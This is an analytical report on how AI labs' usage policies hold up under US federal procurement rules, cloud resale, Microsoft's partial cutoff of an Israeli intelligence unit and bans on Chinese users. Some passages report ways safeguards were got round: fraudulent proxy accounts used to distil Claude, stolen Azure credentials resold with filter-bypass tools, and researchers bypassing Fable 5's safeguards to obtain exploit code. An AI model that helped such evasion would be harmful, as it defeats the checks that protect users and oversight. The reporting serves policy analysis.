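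Whether a lab can restrict the government's use of its model depends mostly on the exact wording of the government's licence. If the licence is limited to the contract's purposes, as it was in the June draft, a lab can sell a model for some uses and withhold others. A licence for any lawful purpose would override the lab's policy. Will quotes the final text at length and compares it with the June draft, but doesn't report a return to the March wording. GSA also said that its revisions were meant to "improve commercial workability", which would be an odd way to describe restoring the term that suppliers had disliked most. The narrower licence is therefore the more likely reading, though a lab's lawyers would want to check the licence paragraph first.

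A model's refusals are slightly less secure than the supplier's prohibitions. GSA has replaced its earlier language on "unbiased AI principles" with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the model will "respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and prioritise accuracy. This is evidently aimed at slanted answers, but an agency might argue that a model which declines to analyse a lawfully obtained file isn't responding to a request for analysis. The supplier could fairly reply that it only has to make reasonable efforts, and a general duty about accuracy supports the agency's argument less well than the explicit ban that GSA removed.

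GSA also kept the right to run automated assessments of the model's bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses, and the agency could complain about the results. A lab might successfully defend a model's refusal under the contract and still lose the customer because the model scored badly.

The purchasing rules weaken suppliers' monitoring terms most. The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, security, maintenance and similar services see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, and it overrides any conflicting data retention rules set by the lab. A lab could argue that checking for misuse is part of providing a safe service, but an agency could reply that the model can summarise documents without anyone at AWS reading them.

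GSA has also created a category called "government usage context", for records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. Records count if, individually or together, they support an inference about nonpublic activities or priorities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July. This makes sense for the government, because a list of the hours at which an agency summarises files from one country could expose an investigation. But the records that would help Anthropic recognise a forbidden project may be the same ones GSA wants suppliers to protect from disclosure.

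So a usage policy's prohibitions are likely to survive US purchasing rules better than the means of enforcing them. The weaker enforcement matters mainly when an agency chooses to ignore the policy.

### What agencies, resellers, clouds and labs wanted

GSA described the clause as a way to safeguard government data, and the final version fits that description better than the first did. An agency has good reasons to resist a long chain of private terms. Its staff can't be expected to know the policies of every company behind a program they bought from Carahsoft, and those policies may conflict. The March licence would have solved that problem by making the law the only limit on use, but it would also have required suppliers to promise something that some of them couldn't deliver.

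Resellers worried mainly about being responsible for companies they don't control. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to limit the March clause to contractors selling AI as a priced product on the schedule. It suggested dividing uses of AI into incidental uses, such as AI built into an office program, supporting uses, and core uses, in which AI produces the result the government is paying for, and applying the clause only to core uses. The coalition has a direct stake, since it says its members account for a significant share of sales under GSA contracts. Its general point still seems right, because a firm that sells accounting services has no more influence over Anthropic's policy than its customers do.

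GSA accepted part of that argument by exempting contractors' internal tools, but it kept AI-enabled document and productivity software within the clause. It also softened the main contractor's duty, which is now to make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, report a material violation within 72 hours and keep evidence that it has passed the clause on. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor pays no more than 25 per cent of the order's value towards removing the system.

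The larger technology companies had different complaints. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, August 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". In response, GSA removed most of the language on bias and stopped requiring contractors to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of open-source components. The same exception covers models whose makers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. It does not cover models with published weights alone, which is still a problem for any cloud company that offers agencies a range of downloadable models.

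Alston & Bird groups the public comments under six topics, including data ownership, alignment with commercial practice and open-source models. A supplier's right to refuse certain uses isn't a separate topic. By then the June draft had removed the provisions that most directly threatened that right. Anthropic presumably opposed the March licence, since it had just given up its Pentagon business over the same principle. OpenAI and Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" or something close to it in their classified contracts, so they had less reason to object to similar words from GSA. The rules on data and foreign components might have mattered more to them.

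The reaction to the final text was mostly relief. Robles (2026) noted in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups requested. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were pleased but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### OneGov and the direct sale

GSA can also deal with the reseller problem by negotiating with the technology company itself. Its OneGov programme arranges prices and terms that every federal agency can use. The programme includes direct contracts, and not only with large companies. In October 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported on a contract, running until September 2028, with a Maryland software firm.

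Anthropic's first OneGov deal offered Claude for Government at $1 per user. GSA announced an expanded agreement on 27 October 2026, days before that offer was due to expire. According to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), agencies now get 40 per cent off Claude usage, pay for what they use and have no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to the same kind of pricing in September. Google was still offering Gemini for 47 cents per agency until mid-November and had announced no new terms.

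The agreement also shows how much Anthropic's position had recovered outside the Pentagon. Eight months after GSA removed Claude from its shared AI service, it was promoting Claude to the whole government. The Department of Health and Human Services had also given Anthropic an award without competition.

The announcement covers prices, and GSA hasn't made clear whether agencies must order from Anthropic or can go through a reseller. If an agency signs with Anthropic, the main legal change is that Anthropic becomes a contractor. It can then bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act without a reseller's help, which Avue could not do successfully. It can also negotiate its usage policy directly with the government instead of relying on a reseller to attach the right document to the order.

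Anthropic would also take on the reseller's duties, including reporting violations of the AI clause and supervising its own subcontractors. If AWS supplied the computers and handled government data, it could become Anthropic's subcontractor, and Anthropic would have to pass GSA's terms down to it. Anthropic would then have more say over how AWS behaved, reversing the usual arrangement on Bedrock, though it would still depend on AWS's machines.

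A direct contract wouldn't let Anthropic cut off an agency during a dispute, because GSA's rule on continued performance also applies to direct sales. A direct contract might even make the rule more effective, since a lab that stopped service would itself be in breach. When a lab stops supplying a reseller, the reseller has to explain the failure to the government.

Even with a direct contract, Anthropic may not be able to see what an agency is doing. That depends on who runs the model, and Claude for Government runs in Palantir's certified environment. If the agency pays by use, Anthropic might infer from a sudden rise in the bill that the agency had started a large project, but not whether it was analysing tax forms or private messages.

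The new prices may affect bargaining power more than the contract terms do. An agency with no minimum purchase can move its work to another model without paying for unused licences, so it has less reason to accept a restriction it dislikes. Costs are also harder to predict. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. An agency that has built Claude into its daily work might find it expensive to keep and hard to replace, which would return some bargaining power to Anthropic.

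GSA gains the most from dealing with labs directly. A lab that once sold through several resellers, each with its own contract, can now reach every civilian agency through one agreement, but it has to satisfy a single negotiator. If GSA later wanted a licence to use a model for any lawful purpose, it could ask for one when the discount came up for renewal, without proposing the term in a public draft.

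## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to Israel's military

GSA's rules make it hard for a supplier to stop serving a US agency that breaks the supplier's terms. Outside the US, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, because its terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract that reportedly forbids them from cutting off services in this way.

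### OpenAI's models on Azure

By March 2024, the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that drew on internal company data. By July 2024, the military had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers to more than 13.6 petabytes, roughly 350 times the space needed to store every book in the Library of Congress.

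The 200-fold rise may partly reflect very low use before the war. The data shows heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models, but not which models the military used or for what. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He said he relied on it to find, for example, conversations between two people within a 50-page document. The military could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems.

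His work closely resembles the invented analyst's. Whether a translated call contributes to an air strike depends on what other people and systems do with it. Another officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said that Arabic speakers are supposed to check translations and that its analysts examine targets independently.

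OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military, and that its policies prohibit customers from using its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. The military had bought the models from Microsoft under Azure's separate terms, as in the Pentagon's early tests, so OpenAI had no account with the military that it could close.

### Two reviews with different results

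Microsoft declined to comment on the Associated Press's findings but published a statement three months later. Microsoft (2025) said that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

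On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine, one of the partners, published its own account, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Before the project, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions, and several sources said it aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

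According to the leaked documents, the military had 11,500 terabytes of data (equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio) on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. But dozens of army units bought services from Microsoft, so the documents don't show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped the army plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

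Microsoft said it never knew that the unit was using its services to collect civilians' calls, and that their relationship was about cybersecurity. The army denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data, but the findings of Microsoft's second review contradicted this.

### How Microsoft found the breach

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for this review. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and Microsoft never opened the ministry's files.

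Microsoft therefore never established what the recordings contained. It inferred misuse from who the customer was, how much it stored and where, which AI tools it bought, and what Microsoft's staff had written about the work. That is reasonable evidence for a decision about a contract, because a signals intelligence unit that fills a foreign data centre and buys a lot of transcription is probably not storing routine administrative records. But the same pattern might fit a lawful archive of enemy military communications, and billing data isn't enough to distinguish that from misuse.

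The first review also relied on documents and interviews, and it found nothing. Microsoft said the August article raised "additional and precise allegations", so the reviewers now knew which unit, country and kind of data to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company couldn't get because of its privacy commitments to customers. He didn't say that encryption made the files unreadable. Microsoft could see that the ministry was buying storage, but it needed outsiders to find out what the storage was for.

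This suggests that without journalists, Microsoft would probably have missed the use or found it much later. Ordinary abuse monitoring isn't designed to examine an archive of audio files, and Microsoft doesn't mention any warning from it. A cloud company could instead watch its own records for warning signs, an obvious one being a sudden rise in transcription by an intelligence agency in wartime, and ask the customer to explain them. Six months before the Guardian's article, the Associated Press had published figures showing very heavy use of such tools.

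Some Microsoft employees may have known more than headquarters did. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 daily, and some had served in it. One intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary could easily guess the purpose once they heard that the unit had run out of room for audio files. Microsoft denies that its leadership was involved in or supported the surveillance project. Both accounts could be true if local staff understood the project and didn't tell their superiors. In that case, headquarters' ignorance would be partly a failure of management and not only a result of protecting customers' privacy.

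### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It hasn't published a list, so it isn't clear whether the unit lost access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own transcription and translation tools, or both.

Microsoft says in its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation, and still helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, but doesn't say whether the ministry offered any evidence.

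A military radio journalist cited by All Israel News said that Unit 8200 had prepared for the partial ban and was continuing its operations. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). The data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the August article. Microsoft's final report mentions a planned transfer to a "competing cloud platform" but attributes this to press reports. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings reached Amazon.

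A criminal case in the United States suggests that the preparations were incomplete. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the 7 October attack, and are relying on six recorded phone calls. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, had told the FBI it couldn't open the original recordings because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. The defence has asked the court to halt the authentication of the copies. The outlet reported no ruling, and the originals may still exist.

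If the report is right, Microsoft's decision blocked access to evidence about a suspect in a mass killing, along with the calls of people suspected of nothing. Microsoft could hardly have separated the two, because it had promised not to look at the content. A company that enforces its terms without reading content has to cut off whole subscriptions, and can't know in advance what else it is cutting off. It could reduce the damage by letting the customer retrieve, under supervision, specific files for a court.

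### Developments in 2026

Microsoft's inquiry expanded from one military unit to the company's Israeli sales office. The head of that office, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an investigation into its work for the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several managers in the office's governance department had also left, and Microsoft put the office under its French subsidiary. Investigators had looked at other military units and at a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. These details come from unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

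In May, EFF, a US digital rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to release the findings of its investigation. Early in June, Microsoft published its final report, a summary that reveals little about what the ministry did. Covington's factual findings hadn't changed since September, and the report doesn't mention the departures in Israel.

The report gives more detail on how Microsoft intends to notice such uses sooner. Microsoft is strengthening its review of national security deals before it signs them, and will re-examine sensitive projects when the work changes or a conflict begins. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) also highlighted a plan to review how the company oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Clearances could matter a great deal, because an employee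 with one may not be free to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. Microsoft doesn't say that this happened in Israel.

Microsoft employees can now use an internal portal to report concerns about how customers use the company's technology, anonymously if they wish. This may be the most useful of the changes, since employees sometimes learn what a project is for without opening a customer's files, but it depends on employees trusting the company. Many had protested against the Israeli contracts, and Globes reported that Microsoft fired two after a protest in Smith's office.

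### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The defence ministry and the army are both customers, according to *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, The Intercept, 2024). Microsoft also bid for the contract and lost. It challenged the result in court before withdrawing, as Globes noted in *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*.

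Leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a finalised version of the contract, are the main evidence that Nimbus limits the companies' power to enforce their terms. The Guardian obtained the documents and reported on them with the same Israeli partners. The Wire's republication of the investigation, *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, describes unusual controls that Israel put into the deal because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza. Pearls and Irritations' republication, under the same title, reports that the companies agreed to disregard their own terms of service and to tip Israel off if a foreign court demanded the country's data.

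Israel's justice ministry warned in a 2022 opinion, quoted by +972 Magazine, that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to court orders to "prevent or restrict services" to Israel. Google and Amazon promised to build data centres in Israel, which makes it harder for foreign regulators to reach the data. Microsoft had no such agreement and kept much of the military's data in the Netherlands, so it was more exposed to European law.

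The contract's details were secret until the leak, and without the full text outsiders can't tell how much of either company's policies still applies.

The reported ban on suspension is also unconfirmed. The Israeli newspaper Globes wrote in May 2026 only that Google and Amazon are "believed" to have accepted protections that make it difficult for them to cancel unilaterally. Nobody has reported a case in which either company wanted to restrict a use and found that it couldn't. It is unclear whether the ban would protect a use that broke another country's law, such as US law.

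Israel signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, before Amazon sold other companies' frontier models through Bedrock. If the contract does stop Amazon from suspending the ministry, Amazon might be unable to remove it for breaking a lab's usage policy, even at the lab's request. The lab would then have to rely on the model's trained refusals or withdraw the model from all of Amazon's customers. No public evidence shows which outside models, if any, the Israeli military uses through Nimbus.

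### Should a cloud company police a state?

Smith defended the decision by saying that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it chooses what to sell and to whom. On this view, Microsoft was declining to store the recordings, under terms that the ministry had accepted, rather than forbidding Israel to make them. The people recorded had no part in that contract, and most Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections, so they had few other ways to object. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) presents the case as a sign that large technology companies are increasingly able to limit surveillance by states.

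That ability also worries the decision's critics. Globes argued in September 2025 that blocking the archive could harm Israel's security, because the technology lets the army catch conversations about planned attacks. Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, asked what the decision meant for an army that depends on American technology companies. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic, and it can threaten an American supplier with exclusion under US law. Israel's position is weaker because it has to rely on a contract with a foreign company many times richer than its defence ministry.

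Sovereignty gives a state the right to decide what its army does, but it doesn't oblige a foreign company to help. The sovereignty objection is stronger when the company has encouraged the state to depend on it. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and its engineers built a system to the unit's needs. A supplier that does this should at least give the customer fair warning before withdrawing. Territory doesn't settle the matter either, because the recordings were in the Netherlands, whose government also has a claim to decide what happens in data centres there.

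Critics can also call the enforcement selective. Microsoft says it has applied its rule on mass surveillance in every country for more than two decades, but Smith named no other military that it has cut off in his statement. Microsoft acted after a leak, months of employee protests and a demand from investors for a review of its oversight. An intelligence agency doing the same thing in a country with less press attention would probably still have its account. Rights groups, by contrast, say Microsoft did too little. In Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), a group of organisations called on the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies, not just the services used by one unit.

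No company can investigate every customer at once, so a company should act on a proven breach even if its enforcement is uneven. It should also publish more about its investigations. If Microsoft disclosed how many government customers it had investigated, and on what kind of evidence, outsiders could judge whether Israel was an exception.

The hardest objection to answer is that, if the unit moved its recordings to Amazon, the surveillance continued without Microsoft. Globes reported estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry was due to renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of the year, on a smaller scale. A customer that has lost one supplier this way will look for a contract that doesn't let the supplier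 suspend service, so the companies with the weakest terms will win the business. Nimbus may already be a contract of this kind.

Enforcement is still disruptive. The unit had to spend weeks preparing for the move, and Israeli investigators may have lost access to evidence they needed. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* said the affair showed the downside of Israel's reliance on global cloud companies. But storage is fairly easy to replace. One source told +972 Magazine that the unit could have bought its own servers for considerably less than it paid Microsoft, though others said the archive was too big for military servers alone. A frontier model is harder to replace, because only a few companies make one and most don't release the weights. A lab and a cloud company acting together could therefore restrict a military's use of a model more than Microsoft could restrict the unit's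 storage of phone calls, unless the military was content with a model whose weights it could download.

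## Barred users who come through the cloud

Microsoft had accepted Israel's defence ministry as a customer before it cut off part of the service. Other users face a ban from the start because of where they are or who owns them, and in practice most of these bans concern China. A barred user may still reach a model through a cloud company, either because the company has its own rules on whom to serve or because it doesn't know who the user is.

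### OpenAI leaves China, Microsoft stays

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would start blocking them in July, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule against use outside the countries it supports. ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* predicted that the block would mainly affect firms whose apps ran on OpenAI's models and Chinese labs that trained their own models on OpenAI's outputs.

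Microsoft kept selling the same models. A spokesperson told the payments news site PYMNTS that its Azure OpenAI offering had not changed, and that eligible customers in China could still use models running in data centres outside the country (*Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*). An eligible company in Shanghai that lost its OpenAI account on 9 July could lawfully use GPT through Azure the same day. This wasn't evasion, because Microsoft was selling under its own terms, as it did with the Pentagon and the Israeli military, and OpenAI's list of countries apparently didn't bind it.

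Some months later, Microsoft limited the offer to enterprises because of local regulatory requirements, as Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. So Chinese regulation, not OpenAI's policy, closed the route for individuals. It is unclear whether Microsoft still serves those enterprises in late 2026, or which of OpenAI's newer models they can get.

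### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic also prohibited use in China, but Chinese companies kept buying Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude those subsidiaries. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company can't use Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic doesn't sell. This includes any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

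Suppose a firm in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a game studio in Singapore. The studio can't use Claude, even if all its staff live in Singapore, which is a supported country. A 45 per cent stake is harder to judge. It falls below the threshold, but Anthropic's rule is about control, and the Shenzhen firm may still control the studio if hundreds of small investors hold the rest.

Ownership is also harder to measure through a chain of companies. If the Shenzhen firm owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the studio, multiplying the stakes gives it only 36 per cent of the studio, but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. Anthropic's stated concern suggests that the studio should count as barred, although its announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership.

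Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees want. It also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to improve rival models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the US and allied countries. This second concern is partly commercial, but the rule also cost Anthropic some business, and an executive discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

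The rule is broad enough to bar the game studio, which probably poses no military risk. It is also incomplete, because a firm with no Chinese owners could use Claude to do contract work for a Chinese lab. Anthropic uses ownership as a proxy for what it cares about, presumably because outsiders can sometimes look up who owns a firm.

### What a cloud company can check

A cloud reseller usually knows more about the customer's identity than the lab does, because it has the billing address, the payment details and often a signed contract. To apply Anthropic's rule, it would have to identify the legal entity that holds the account, then trace that entity's owners through company registers or commercial databases, and ask for documents where the records are incomplete. Some countries don't publish company owners at all. The reseller would also have to repeat the check, since a customer's majority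 owner can change within months.

It would then need to block Claude without closing the account, because the Singapore studio may be an acceptable AWS customer that rents storage and uses other developers' models. Bedrock can already do this by country. In *Bedrock Claude Model Access Request Failure*, an old thread on AWS's user forum, a customer had obtained access to Amazon's and Meta's models but was told that Claude wasn't available in their country. Another user suggested that the customer's AWS account was contracted in China. The request had gone to a US data centre region, so AWS apparently based its decision on the account rather than the data centre's location.

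No one appears to have published a description of an equivalent ownership check at AWS or Google Cloud. Either company may run one privately, and Anthropic may require one in a contract that outsiders can't see. But Bedrock's form for first-time Claude customers wouldn't be enough, because customers get access before anyone vets their answers.

The contract terms help Anthropic only after it suspects someone. An older version of its Bedrock terms limited customers and their users to supported countries and prohibited them from training competing models. The August 2025 version predates the ownership rule by a month, but the rule may still bind Bedrock customers through the agreement's list of supported countries.

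On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic could itself refuse to serve a company it knew was barred. But Microsoft handles login and billing, so Anthropic would need Microsoft to pass on enough information to identify the company. When a partner resells access, there is another firm in between, and it may be the only one that has met the customer.

### Distillation through intermediaries

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build a competitor.

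Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools.

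The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which an ordinary office worker could reach in a few months. Many of them may therefore have looked normal individually. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing traffic across accounts, where tens of thousands of variations on the same request stood out.

The labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access without Anthropic's permission. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own platform and third-party clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic gave no breakdown by platform, so the share that passed through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry is unknown.

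That gap matters because the cloud companies hold the evidence. AWS's terms no longer let it share customers' content with Anthropic, so AWS has to detect a campaign on Bedrock on its own, and it can see only the part that runs there. Anthropic says it shares technical warning signs with cloud providers and other labs, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This kind of sharing could work without disclosing the text of requests, but it depends on goodwill between competitors.

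Anthropic has fairly strong evidence of who was behind the accounts. It matched request metadata to individual DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's product plans. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions. But Anthropic published little that an outsider could check, and it sells a competing product.

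Anthropic's claim about the effect is weaker. It argued that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text compared with what a lab uses to train a model from scratch. A well-chosen set of that size can still change how a finished model behaves, so the claim could be true, but the number of exchanges doesn't establish it.

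The MiniMax case also shows that detection alone achieved little. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running, yet when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in such a network, a new one replaces it.

### The US accusations and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies of extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three labs that Anthropic had already identified. It called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and listed cloud providers among the routes they used,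 together with the US labs' own services, third-party aggregators and a grey market of proxies.

The agencies said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Customers had been able to use Fable for only about ten weeks by then, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule had covered it from the start. The rule didn't prevent Moonshot from getting access, though the retained traffic may have helped investigators identify the company.

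The agencies' account has some problems. They dated DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also said the data went into DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, which DeepSeek had first released by January 2025, though later updates to those models may explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. None of this makes the central accusation unlikely, but the agencies seem to have compiled the lists less carefully than their confident summary suggests.

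China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026).

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports a fuller answer from the commerce ministry. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July it had said that many US companies trained on the outputs of Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.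 Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The double standard argument only partly answers the charge. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected that the companies had disguised their access to models they weren't allowed to use. An American firm that downloads a Chinese model with published weights needs no disguise, provided it follows the licence. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because most of what the agencies know probably comes from the labs' private records or from intelligence, which readers can't check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but noted that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

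The agencies recommended that US companies look for abnormal traffic, share what they find across labs, clouds and aggregators, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. The last measure could hurt innocent customers. A bank that sends thousands of similar requests for a legitimate reason might get slightly worse answers and never find out. On Bedrock, AWS would also have to alter the answers, because it runs the model, and would then be secretly degrading a service its own customer was paying for.

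### Stolen Azure accounts

Some intermediaries use a real customer's account without the customer's knowledge. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing Azure customers' access credentials, using them to reach OpenAI's image generator, and reselling that access with tools for bypassing the safety filters. Buyers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified others in the United States.

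Identity or ownership checks wouldn't have caught this group, because the accounts belonged to legitimate companies and Microsoft's records would have shown those companies as the users. The useful warning sign was a change in behaviour, such as a company that had never generated images suddenly requesting many of them.

Because Microsoft ran the models on Azure, it could investigate and cancel the stolen credentials without waiting for OpenAI. It also had reasons to act that it lacks when an ordinary paying customer breaks a lab's rules, since the group was harming Microsoft's customers and running up charges on their accounts. The lawsuit disrupted one service and probably frightened its operators, but Microsoft published no figures that would show how much of this trade survived.

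### A government bars foreigners from a model

In June 2026 the US government imposed a much wider ban than any lab had. It placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

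The cloud companies couldn't solve that problem either. According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS announced the withdrawal that same evening, US time, and it covered every region. AWS knows that a hospital in Ohio has an account, but not which of the hospital's programmers is a Canadian citizen, and the hospital may have no lawful or practical way to sort its staff by citizenship before the next shift.

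The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own service the next day and promised to restore access through the clouds "as quickly as possible", so resellers' customers had to wait longer.

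The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department had most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that an export needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese firms. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind. Because the order targeted Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, some people suspected that the government was singling it out.

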